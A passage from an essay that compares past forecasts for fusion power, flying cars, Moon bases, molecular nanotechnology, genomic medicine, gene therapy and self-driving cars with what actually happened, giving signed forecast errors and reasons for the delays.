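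Lack of money probably explains much of the delay in fusion since about 1980. It explains little of the delay at ITER, and it does not excuse Bhabha, who gave a date without making it depend on a budget. One researcher in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?* expects progress in proportion to resources. Even if that is right, anyone whose date depends on a budget also has to estimate how likely that budget is.

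According to an old joke, fusion is always 30 years away. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) reviewed published estimates of the wait. Shutaro Takeda, who also works for a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that the review covered 45 publications from 1985 to 2022, and that the expected wait had fallen from 28.3 years to 17.8 over two decades. He sees this as progress, and it does show that the joke is wrong. But if the earlier publications had been right, the wait would have fallen to 8.3 years, so the expected date has slipped by almost half a year for every year that passed.

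Private companies now promise much earlier dates. Helion Energy agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, but it missed its target of demonstrating net electricity in 2024. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, said in 2018 that it aimed for net energy from its test machine by 2025. It later moved that date to 2027, and it plans a power plant in Virginia for the early 2030s.

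Fusion research has made technical progress. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. According to a sceptical analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, the best tokamak results are closer to a practical power source than the laser results, but still inadequate. Fusion has not reached its capability date on any definition that requires a working power plant.

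### Flying cars and jetpacks

Henry Ford predicted in 1940 that "a combination airplane and motorcar is coming", without saying when. In 1943 the aviation publicist Harry Bruno predicted that cars would decline almost as soon as the Second World War ended, and that helicopters would replace them as popular transport. In 2017 the taxi company Uber planned to demonstrate electric air taxis in 2020 and to carry paying passengers in 2023. It did neither, and sold its air-taxi business to Joby Aviation at the end of 2020.

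Flying cars have been harder to sell than to build. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a small car that could tow its folded wings and tail, first flew in 1949. American regulators approved it in 1956, but Taylor never attracted enough orders for mass production and built only about half a dozen. It also needed a runway, which made it much less useful than the flying cars people imagined taking off from their driveways.

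A machine that takes off vertically needs a great deal of power. The theoretical minimum for hovering is

*W*^1.5 / √(2*ρA*)

where *W* is the weight in newtons, *ρ* is the density of air and *A* is the area the rotors sweep. A 1,500-kilogram vehicle with a single rotor five metres across needs at least 260 kilowatts or so, while an ordinary car uses about 20 at motorway speed. Halving the rotor's diameter would make the vehicle easier to park, but it would double the power and usually make the vehicle louder. Jetpacks are worse still, because a person can't carry anything that moves a large volume of air. The Bell Rocket Belt, which first flew freely in 1961, could stay up for about 20 seconds.

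Safety and traffic are just as hard. Private and other small-scale flying in the United States has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, while driving causes about one death per 2.4 million hours, assuming cars average 35 miles an hour. Flying cars would also overwhelm air traffic controllers. About 5,000 aircraft are in American skies at the busiest times, and putting one in a thousand of the country's road vehicles in the air at once would add more than 250,000.

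In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, first published in 2018, the engineer J. Storrs Hall argues that flying cars were practical. He compared predictions from mid-century science fiction with what happened, and found that those needing little energy had mostly come true, while those needing a lot had mostly failed. American energy use per person had risen for generations until it levelled off in the 1970s. Hall blames regulation, lawsuits and a culture that had turned against energy and technology for holding back both flying cars and nuclear power.

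Light aircraft are Hall's best example. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 of them and other small civil aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed much of the fall on the cost of lawsuits. After Congress limited their liability for older aircraft in 1994, deliveries recovered to a peak of only about 3,000 a year, so lawsuits were probably just one of the causes. The Aerocar doesn't fit Hall's explanation, because it failed to sell in the 1950s and 1960s, when the light-aircraft industry was healthy and energy use was still rising. Nuclear power fits better, since reactors sold in large numbers before their costs rose.

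Electric air taxis avoid some of these problems by using several quiet rotors, professional pilots and fixed landing sites. In October 2023, China certified a pilotless two-seater made by EHang. The US Federal Aviation Administration published rules for training pilots and operating such aircraft in 2024. But at the end of 2025, neither Joby, which had once planned to start service in 2024, nor its rival Archer had the type certificate required for ordinary commercial service. Even if the companies succeed, they will offer something closer to a quieter, cheaper helicopter service than to a flying car for every household.

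### Moon bases

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a Space Task Group chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew gave President Nixon a plan for what to do next. Its fastest schedule put a base on the Moon in 1978 and astronauts on Mars in 1981. Slower versions moved the base to 1980 or 1983. All of them required far more money than NASA was getting.

NASA's budget had already peaked in 1966, at more than 4 percent of federal spending, and by the mid-1970s it had fallen to about 1 percent. Nixon said in March 1970 that space would have to compete with other national priorities. NASA cancelled the last three planned Apollo landings that year, and in 1972 Nixon approved the space shuttle, which could not leave Earth orbit. The planners had described what NASA could do with enough money, when its budget had been falling for three years. That alone made their dates poor forecasts,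 regardless of whether the engineering was sound.

Some of the engineering was also unproven. Apollo crews spent at most about three days on the surface. A permanent base needs power through lunar nights that last two weeks at most sites, protection from radiation, and equipment that survives abrasive dust. Crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously since 2000, showing that people can stay in space for long periods, but the station is close enough to Earth for regular supplies and a quick return. A small lunar base was probably possible by the 1980s with Apollo-era funding, but a self-sufficient settlement was not, and nobody has since shown how to build one.

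Later presidents repeated the promise. George H. W. Bush proposed a return to the Moon in 1989, but Congress would not fund it. In 2004 George W. Bush set a 2020 deadline for a return, but the Obama administration cancelled his programme in 2010 because it was late and short of money. In 2019 the Trump administration set a landing date of 2024 for what became the Artemis programme.

Artemis has had steadier funding but has still run late. Congress wanted its large rocket, the Space Launch System, ready by the end of 2016, and it first flew in November 2022. Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. By then, NASA had changed the next mission, due in 2027, to a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to 2028. An executive order from December 2025 calls for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. If NASA meets that date, the base will come 52 years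 after the date in the Space Task Group's fastest schedule, though no government was paying to build one for most of that time.

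## Molecular nanotechnology, the Human Genome Project and gene therapy

People can disagree about whether the promised molecular machines and genetic medicine have arrived, whereas reactors and Moon bases are easy to count. Nanotechnology became a large industry, but nobody has built the machines that its best-known advocate described. Geneticists finished sequencing the human genome two years early, but many of the medical benefits they expected came late or have not come yet. Gene therapy now works for some patients with rare diseases, decades after the first trial and often at a price of millions of dollars per patient.

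### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines far smaller than a living cell that would build objects by putting reactive molecules exactly where a design required them. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so a few could multiply until there were enough to make full-sized goods from cheap chemicals. Drexler thought related machines could repair damaged cells.

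Chemists normally mix molecules in a solution, where they collide at random until some react. In molecular manufacturing, as Forrest explains in *Molecular manufacturing and technology planning*, a programmable machine would instead bring individual molecules together at a controlled angle, so that they react at one site. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed gears, bearings and robot arms made of stiff, diamond-like carbon that would work in a vacuum. The tip of an arm would carry a reactive fragment, press it against the workpiece until it bonded, and go back for another. He calculated that a factory full of these devices could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

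These calculations concerned what physics permits and included no schedule for building anything. Drexler was fairly cautious about dates. He told a US Senate subcommittee in 1992 that it would not be surprising to see major applications in 15 years, or by 2007. Others were bolder. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small advocacy group founded in 2002, thought that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, probably would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected it to provide effective tools against poverty, pollution and disease "by the 2020s", which on the most generous reading means by the end of 2029.

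### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. A chemical reaction depends on the positions of perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms, so Smalley reasoned that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one. He argued that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space, and too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger would not come off in the right place. Putting every atom where a designer wanted it would take what Smalley called "magic fingers", a phrase that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later quoted against him.

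Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, also published by the Foresight Institute, that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, and enzymes and ribosomes already carry out precise chemistry without fingers. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, joins amino acids one at a time in the order that genetic instructions specify, without gripping each atom separately.

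Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in a chemists' magazine that December. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced the exchange as a dispute over a question fundamental to the field's future. The Foresight Institute, which was not neutral, reported that Smalley now agreed that an assembler could use something like an enzyme or a ribosome. But Smalley pointed out that enzymes work in water, and asked how a water-based system could make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He also denied that pushing two molecules together is enough to make them react as intended. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, and that precise positioning would do much of what a solvent or an enzyme does in ordinary chemistry.

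Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a device nobody had proposed. Smalley's later objection is harder to dismiss. Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can build proteins in water, but it doesn't follow that a dry machine could build diamond-like parts, let alone copy itself. Only experiments could settle that question, and hardly any had been done by 2003.

The US National Research Council reached much the same view in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the government's nanotechnology programme. Its committee considered whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision, and found that theoretical calculations could not reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would eventually be. In passages quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward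 molecular manufacturing*, the committee added that experiments to support such predictions did not appear to exist, and recommended doing some. The committee did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, but anyone who promised it by 2015 was guessing, because nobody had yet tested its basic operations.

### How the word changed its meaning

Meanwhile the word "nanotechnology" had come to mean something much broader. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, applied it to research and development at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, according to the National Research Council. That includes coatings, catalysts, sunscreen particles and computer chips, none of which needs an assembler.

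Drexler's supporters complained that the money had not gone to the research politicians meant to fund. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, said that lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of molecular manufacturing rather than "stain-free nano-pants". A later article in the magazine claimed that virtually all the federal money had gone to more mundane nanoscale research.

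The broader definition made market forecasts easier to meet. In 2001, officials at the National Science Foundation forecast that annual sales of products involving nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion by 2015. Lux Research, a consultancy, later estimated that sales had passed that figure in 2013. Its total included the full price of finished goods that contained some nanomaterial, even if the material only slightly improved one component. By that measure, the signed error was −2 years. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology considered the machines in *Engines of Creation* "almost certain" by 2020, and the error for that forecast is already at least +6 years.

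Researchers can now place atoms precisely, but only in small numbers or in special settings. In 1989, physicists at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing uses the same kind of microscope to position phosphorus atoms in silicon, and in December 2025 its scientists published results from an 11-qubit quantum processor made this way. Other laboratories fold DNA into chosen shapes or design new proteins, which assemble themselves in water. Nobody has reported a general-purpose machine that builds large objects by positioning molecules, or one that builds a copy of itself.

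Lack of money partly excuses the missed forecasts, as it did for fusion. This is harder to test for molecular manufacturing, which never had an equivalent of the tokamak programme, whose large machines produced results that could be checked against the designers' expectations. The case is therefore good evidence that advocates misjudged the date, but it gives little indication of how long the work would take with funding.

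### What the genome's leaders promised

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, had plenty of money and a clear goal. On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a first survey of the genome at the White House. Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome independently, joined him. Clinton predicted a revolution in the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). Venter saw "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

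At a briefing afterwards, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs would come. Venter declined to predict which diseases would see breakthroughs first and warned that the most important ones might take longer. Collins predicted that within ten years people would be able to find out which common illnesses their genes put them at risk of, and that in 15 or 20 years there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" (White House, *White House Press Briefing*, 2000).

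*Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) had already described what a visit to the doctor might be like in 2010. John, a hypothetical 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests and learns that he has six times the usual risk of lung cancer and two and a half times the usual risk of heart disease. His doctor prescribes a preventive drug to suit his genes, and the shock of the results persuades John to give up smoking.

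The forecasts for later years were just as specific. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected new gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020, and thought doctors would probably be analysing the genes of every tumour by then. Collins told a conference in Lyons that the average lifespan would reach 90 by 2030, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*. American life expectancy was about 79 in 2024. According to a forecast in the Human Genome Project Information Archive, there would be at least six times as many drugs in 2020 as the "500 or so" of 2000, which implied at least 2,500 new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) main drug centre approved somewhat over 600 in those two decades.

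| Forecast | Date forecast | What happened | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete human sequence | 2005 | Finished in 2003 | −2 |
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Available by 2010 | about 0 |
| Ordinary doctors use a panel of tests, as in John's case | 2010 | Not routine by 2026 | at least +16 |
| Genetic analysis of every tumour | 2020 | Common for some advanced cancers, far from universal | at least +6 |
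| Complete transformation of drug treatment | 2015–2020 | Limited to particular diseases | at least +6 |

The forecasts that came true were about sequencing and testing. Those that failed required the tests and drugs to change ordinary medical care.

### Collins's own review

In *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), Collins reviewed the predictions he had made in 2000 and judged that all of them had come true, with caveats. In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (2019), Michael Joyner and Nigel Paneth concluded that the predictions in his 1999 lecture had not. Both verdicts can be right because they concern different forecasts. In 2000 Collins predicted that tests would be available, that some interventions would exist and that many family doctors would "begin to practise genetic medicine", whereas in the lecture he described a patient whose health improved as a result.

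Collins wrote that the Human Genome Project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals", although sequencing costs had fallen sharply. According to Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010), he also said that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped. He explained the gap between predictions and results with Amara's law, which he called the First Law of Technology.

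But people can also use the law to excuse an indefinite delay. In 2000 Collins expected the transformation between 2015 and 2020. In 2010 he said that most of it lay 10 to 20 years ahead, according to HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10*. His expected date had slipped by five to ten years in a decade, at least as fast as the date for fusion power has slipped. In another anniversary article, *A genome story*, Collins hoped for a long list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes", which makes the forecast impossible to score.

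### Why common diseases resisted

Geneticists had good reasons for their optimism. They had already traced several rare disorders, such as cystic fibrosis, to faults in single genes. They knew that heart disease and diabetes also run in families, and they thought a complete sequence would help them find the genes responsible. Collins and colleagues reported that researchers expected diabetes to involve five to ten genes, perhaps more.

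The main method was the genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of thousands of people who have a disease with that of people who don't, and looks for variants more common among the patients. In *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, Sturdy (2025) describes how British researchers applied it to seven common diseases and in 2007 reported 24 places in the genome with a strong statistical link to one of them. The method clearly worked, but each variant raised the risk only slightly, and the researchers saw little potential for useful predictions even if doctors combined the variants.

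Another British project, which began in 2010, read the protein-coding parts of the genome in much finer detail to look for rarer variants with larger effects that the first studies might have missed. By 2015 its researchers had found new links to disease but no low-frequency variants with large effects on the traits they examined. Geneticists have since linked more than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes alone.

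A simple calculation shows why this makes prediction difficult. Suppose that 100 independent variants affect a disease, that half the population carries each one, and that each multiplies a person's odds of the disease by 1.1. Most people carry close to 50, so their risks are similar. Only about 3 percent carry 60 or more. Someone with exactly 60 has 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the odds of someone with 50. If the person with 50 has a 10 percent chance of getting the disease, the person with 60 has a 22 percent chance. Most people with 60 or more would never become ill, and most cases would occur in the much larger group who carry close to 50.

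In *Deflating the Genomic Bubble* (2011), Evans, Meslin and colleagues made the same point about real diseases. An American's lifetime risk of Crohn's disease is about 1 in 1,000, and they asked how much it would help a patient or doctor to learn that the patient's own risk was 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000. They also doubted that people would behave like John, because there was little evidence that learning of a genetic risk led to lasting changes in diet or exercise. If it did, people who learned that their risk was low might take less care.

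Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, cited a test of genetic predictions for heart disease as a sign of the genome's limited medical use. Researchers in Boston had followed about 19,000 women for 12 years and scored them on 101 variants linked to heart disease. The score did not improve on the usual risk factors, but asking about family history did help.

Genetics has done more for drug development and for particular groups of patients. In 2003, researchers found that faults in the PCSK9 gene could cause very high cholesterol, and the first drugs to block its protein reached the market in 2015. Doctors now choose some cancer drugs according to the mutations in a tumour. In Britain, research funding moved from common diseases towards cancer and rare disorders, where a single mutation often matters a great deal. Sturdy judges that even there the benefits have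 generally been modest or confined to small groups. In 2011, Evans and colleagues thought the promise was real but expected that turning discoveries into treatments would take a long time.

### Gene therapy's first thirty years

In gene therapy, doctors add, replace, switch off or edit a gene, either inside the patient's body or in cells that they remove, treat and return. They often carry the new gene into cells with a *vector*, usually a virus altered so that it cannot cause its normal disease. The American scientists Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin set out the case for gene therapy in 1972.

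The first approved gene therapy trial began in September 1990 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Doctors took white blood cells from Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with an inherited immune deficiency, added a working copy of the gene she lacked, and returned the cells to her. Her health improved, but she was also taking a drug that supplied the missing enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the new gene had helped.

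By 1995, more than 100 gene therapy trials had won approval. That year the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky to review the field. The panel found that none of the trials had definitively shown a benefit to patients. It accused researchers and their sponsors of overselling their results and leading the public to believe that gene therapy was much further along than it was. The vectors were inefficient and poorly understood, so the panel recommended more basic research.

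In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder that he was controlling with diet and medication, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors infused him with a high dose of a virus carrying the gene he needed. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. Regulators halted the university's trials and tightened supervision of gene therapy.

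The first clear success came only months afterwards, in 2000, when doctors in Paris reported that they had restored the immune systems of infants with a different inherited deficiency. But the vector sometimes inserted the new gene next to one that promotes cancer. Of 20 children treated in Paris and London, five developed leukaemia and one of them died. Researchers spent much of the next decade making safer vectors.

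### Approvals and prices

China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, on evidence that many foreign scientists considered thin. In 2012, European regulators approved Glybera for a rare fat-processing disorder. It cost about $1 million, only one patient received it commercially, and its maker withdrew it in 2017. In 2016, 26 years after DeSilva's trial, Europe approved a gene therapy for the immune deficiency she had.

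The United States approved its first gene therapy, Kymriah, in 2017. It modifies a patient's own immune cells to attack leukaemia. Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, followed later that year. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) cites two counts of products approved worldwide by 2023, one of 22 and one of more than 100. The larger count also includes other cell therapies and RNA-based treatments.

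Britain approved the first medicine to use CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, in November 2023, and the United States followed the next month. The medicine, Casgevy, treats sickle cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin deforms red blood cells and causes attacks of severe pain. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, and the manufacturer edits them so that they make the form of haemoglobin that people normally have before birth. Chemotherapy then clears the patient's old bone marrow before doctors return the edited cells. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe attack.

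American list prices have risen with the approvals.

| Treatment | Disease | US approval | US launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kymriah | Leukaemia | 2017 | $475,000 |
| Luxturna | Inherited blindness | 2017 | $850,000 |
| Zolgensma | Spinal muscular atrophy | 2019 | $2.1 million |
| Hemgenix | Haemophilia B | 2022 | $3.5 million |
| Casgevy | Sickle cell disease | 2023 | $2.2 million |
| Lenmeldy | Metachromatic leukodystrophy | 2024 | $4.25 million |

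A single treatment can still be worth the money if it replaces decades of care, but nobody yet knows how long some of the effects last. Selling the treatments has also proved difficult. In February 2025, Pfizer stopped selling its haemophilia therapy worldwide less than a year after American regulators had approved it, because few patients and doctors were interested. Bluebird bio, which had three approved gene therapies and had once been worth about $10 billion, was sold the same year for well under $100 million.

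Regulators kept approving gene therapies through the end of 2025, mostly for rare diseases. That year, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed for his mutation in about six months. FDA officials then outlined a way to approve such individual treatments without a conventional trial for each one. If this approach works, it could remove one of the main obstacles to treating very rare diseases, but the treatments would still need funding.

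### Whether gene therapy fits Amara's law

Gene therapy fits the first half of Amara's law well. Orkin and Motulsky's panel documented the inflated expectations of the early 1990s, and the first American approval came 27 years after the first trial and 45 years after Friedmann and Roblin's article. Even the Paris success came 28 years after the article, longer than the ten to twenty years Rodney Brooks allows for turning an idea into a solid demonstration. These figures measure how long development took, not how early or late any forecast was. CRISPR went from a laboratory method in 2012 to an approved medicine in 11 years, helped by cell-handling and transplant techniques that doctors had already developed.

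Whether people underestimated gene therapy's long-run effect, as the second half of the law requires, depends on whose expectations count. Investors who abandoned the field after Gelsinger's death did underestimate it, but people who expected gene therapy to transform medicine in general did not, since the therapy still reaches few patients and does little for the common diseases Clinton talked about.

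Contrary to what the hype cycle would predict, expectations did not settle down after the early disappointments. Hilberg and colleagues studied 176 British and American newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023 and found the coverage overwhelmingly positive, with little attention to prices, failed companies or uncertain long-term results. They suggest this may be a second wave of hype. They also cite a review of the opinions of 1,430 rare-disease researchers, who expected genetic therapies to be the standard treatment for rare genetic diseases before 2036.

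## Self-driving cars and the gap between demonstration and deployment

Self-driving cars resemble modern AI more closely than reactors or gene therapies do, because the hard part is writing software that can handle situations its designers did not foresee. Impressive demonstrations came long before anyone could buy a ride. In 1995 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in Navlab 5, a minivan that steered itself for about 98 percent of the 2,850 miles while they worked the accelerator and brake. In October 2015 a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. By then, executives had begun to announce when the public would be able to ride in driverless cars.

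### What the companies promised

Elon Musk of Tesla made his promises in a Fortune interview, at a company event and on an earnings call. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's car project before it became Waymo, gave a deadline in a TED talk, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer gave one in an online essay. Ford and Waymo announced theirs to the press, and General Motors (GM), which owned the start-up Cruise, gave its deadline to investors.

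| Who and when | Claim | What happened | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, March 2015 | His son, 11, would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo first let teenagers ride alone in 2025, in Phoenix | +6 in Phoenix, more elsewhere |
| Musk, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla ran some cars without a human monitor from January 2026, in a few cities | at least +9 |
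| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume driverless car in a ride service in 2021 | Ford and its partners closed Argo AI, which was developing the software, in 2022 | at least +5 |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 | at least +5 |
| GM, November 2017 | Driverless rides at scale in big cities in 2019 | Cruise sold a limited number from 2022, and GM stopped paying for it in 2024 | at least +7 |
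| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | About 70,000 paid rides a day in March 2026 | at least +4 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,500 on the Texas register in November 2026 | at least +6 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Seven markets in October 2026 | at least +1 |

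Cruise came closest to keeping its promise before it failed. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM gave up on the service the next year, after spending more than $10 billion.

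Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told people to expect one million trips a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. Waymo sold about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives 250,000 for April 2025 and 500,000 for March 2026. Ridership therefore grew fivefold in eleven months but only doubled in the next eleven. It has probably risen since March, but news reports in December 2026 were still using the March figure, so Waymo will probably miss the target.

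### The services in late 2026

Waymo carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The California regulator's data for September 2026 include 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides, or about 357,000 a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) also reports that the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes it harder for the business to turn a profit.

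Tesla is much further behind. Its Austin fleet seems to have stopped using human monitors altogether only in the summer (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). Its cars covered 3.1 million miles without a driver from 22 January to 18 October (TecnoAndroid, *Robotaxi Tesla*, 2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, it still needs someone behind the wheel. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars in November, 186 more than Waymo, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a registered car may not be carrying anyone. In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles but did not explain whether they included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

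People still help driverless cars remotely. Cruise admitted in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 40 or so. When a car requests help, such as with getting round an obstruction, an assistant gives guidance while the software keeps control of the driving. With so few assistants per car, the software is clearly handling most situations without help.

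Waymo has published crash data for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries. Waymo estimates that there were 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3, compared with 58 for human drivers. Understanding AI, in an outside review of 45 of the most serious crashes from an earlier period, found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

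The comparison is limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) reported, and Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets. The data are therefore weak evidence that the cars are safe on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because of the same problem with construction zones.

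Whether this counts as late success or failure depends on whether the forecaster meant the first public service or wide use. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, which is a reasonable date for the first. Someone who predicted in 2015 that people would be able to hail a driverless car somewhere by 2020 was right. Wide ordinary use is still far off. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, says Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year. At that rate, they cover Waymo's 270 million miles in about 47 minutes. "Late success" is the better description of the technology, because the service works and is growing, but Zimmer and Musk promised wide use and were badly wrong.

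### Why a good demonstration is weak evidence

A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles on average still has an 82 percent chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one. A car that makes one every million miles would almost always complete the trip safely, so a passenger who has seen one faultless ride can hardly tell the two cars apart. The company also chooses the route, weather and time of day for the demonstration.

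Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision team from 2017 to 2022, had a faultless ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the work that follows such a demonstration a "march of nines". A system has its first nine when it works 90 percent of the time and its second when it works 99 percent of the time, and Karpathy thinks each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that his team completed two or three nines in five years.

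If each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold reduction in errors, takes two years, a car that errs once every 100 miles needs about twelve years to reach one error every 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate of deaths on American roads. The comparison is crude because most driving mistakes aren't fatal, and Karpathy's rule comes from experience rather than measurement. But the rule does explain how a project can look nearly finished for a decade while its engineers make steady progress.

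Progress slows in this way because rare situations cause most of the remaining errors. Engineers see common problems every day and fix them first, which leaves a very large number of unusual situations, each of which may occur only once in hundreds of thousands of miles. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several that Waymo's cars handled badly, including flooded streets, a power cut and stopped school buses with flashing red lights. A human driver who has never seen a flooded street can usually work out what to do. Waymo's cars also run the same software, so many of them can make the same mistake.

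### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, their chance of covering one mile without a death would be *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109, and their chance of covering *n* miles would be *R*ⁿ. The longer they go without a death, the harder it becomes to believe that they are as dangerous as that. For 95 percent confidence, *R*ⁿ has to fall to 5 percent:

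*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

In "Driving to Safety" (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million miles by 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. In practice, regulators let companies expand gradually, and most of the safety evidence has come from the paid services.

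Waymo's 270 million miles are close to the required distance, but at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars by the end of 2025. In both cases, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Average American driving would lead to about three deaths over the same distance, so two deaths, or slightly more, are little evidence either way. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and the drop from 58 serious-injury crashes to 3 is far too large to be chance.

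Tesla's much shorter record is harder to interpret. It reports no injuries in its 3.1 million driverless miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 crashes with injuries. If that estimate is right, cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing no injuries over that distance. But at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the expected number is 2.4, and the chance of none is about 9 percent. City streets have more crashes than the average road, so Tesla's higher estimate may be fair. Tesla has driven about 1 percent of the distance required to assess its death rate.

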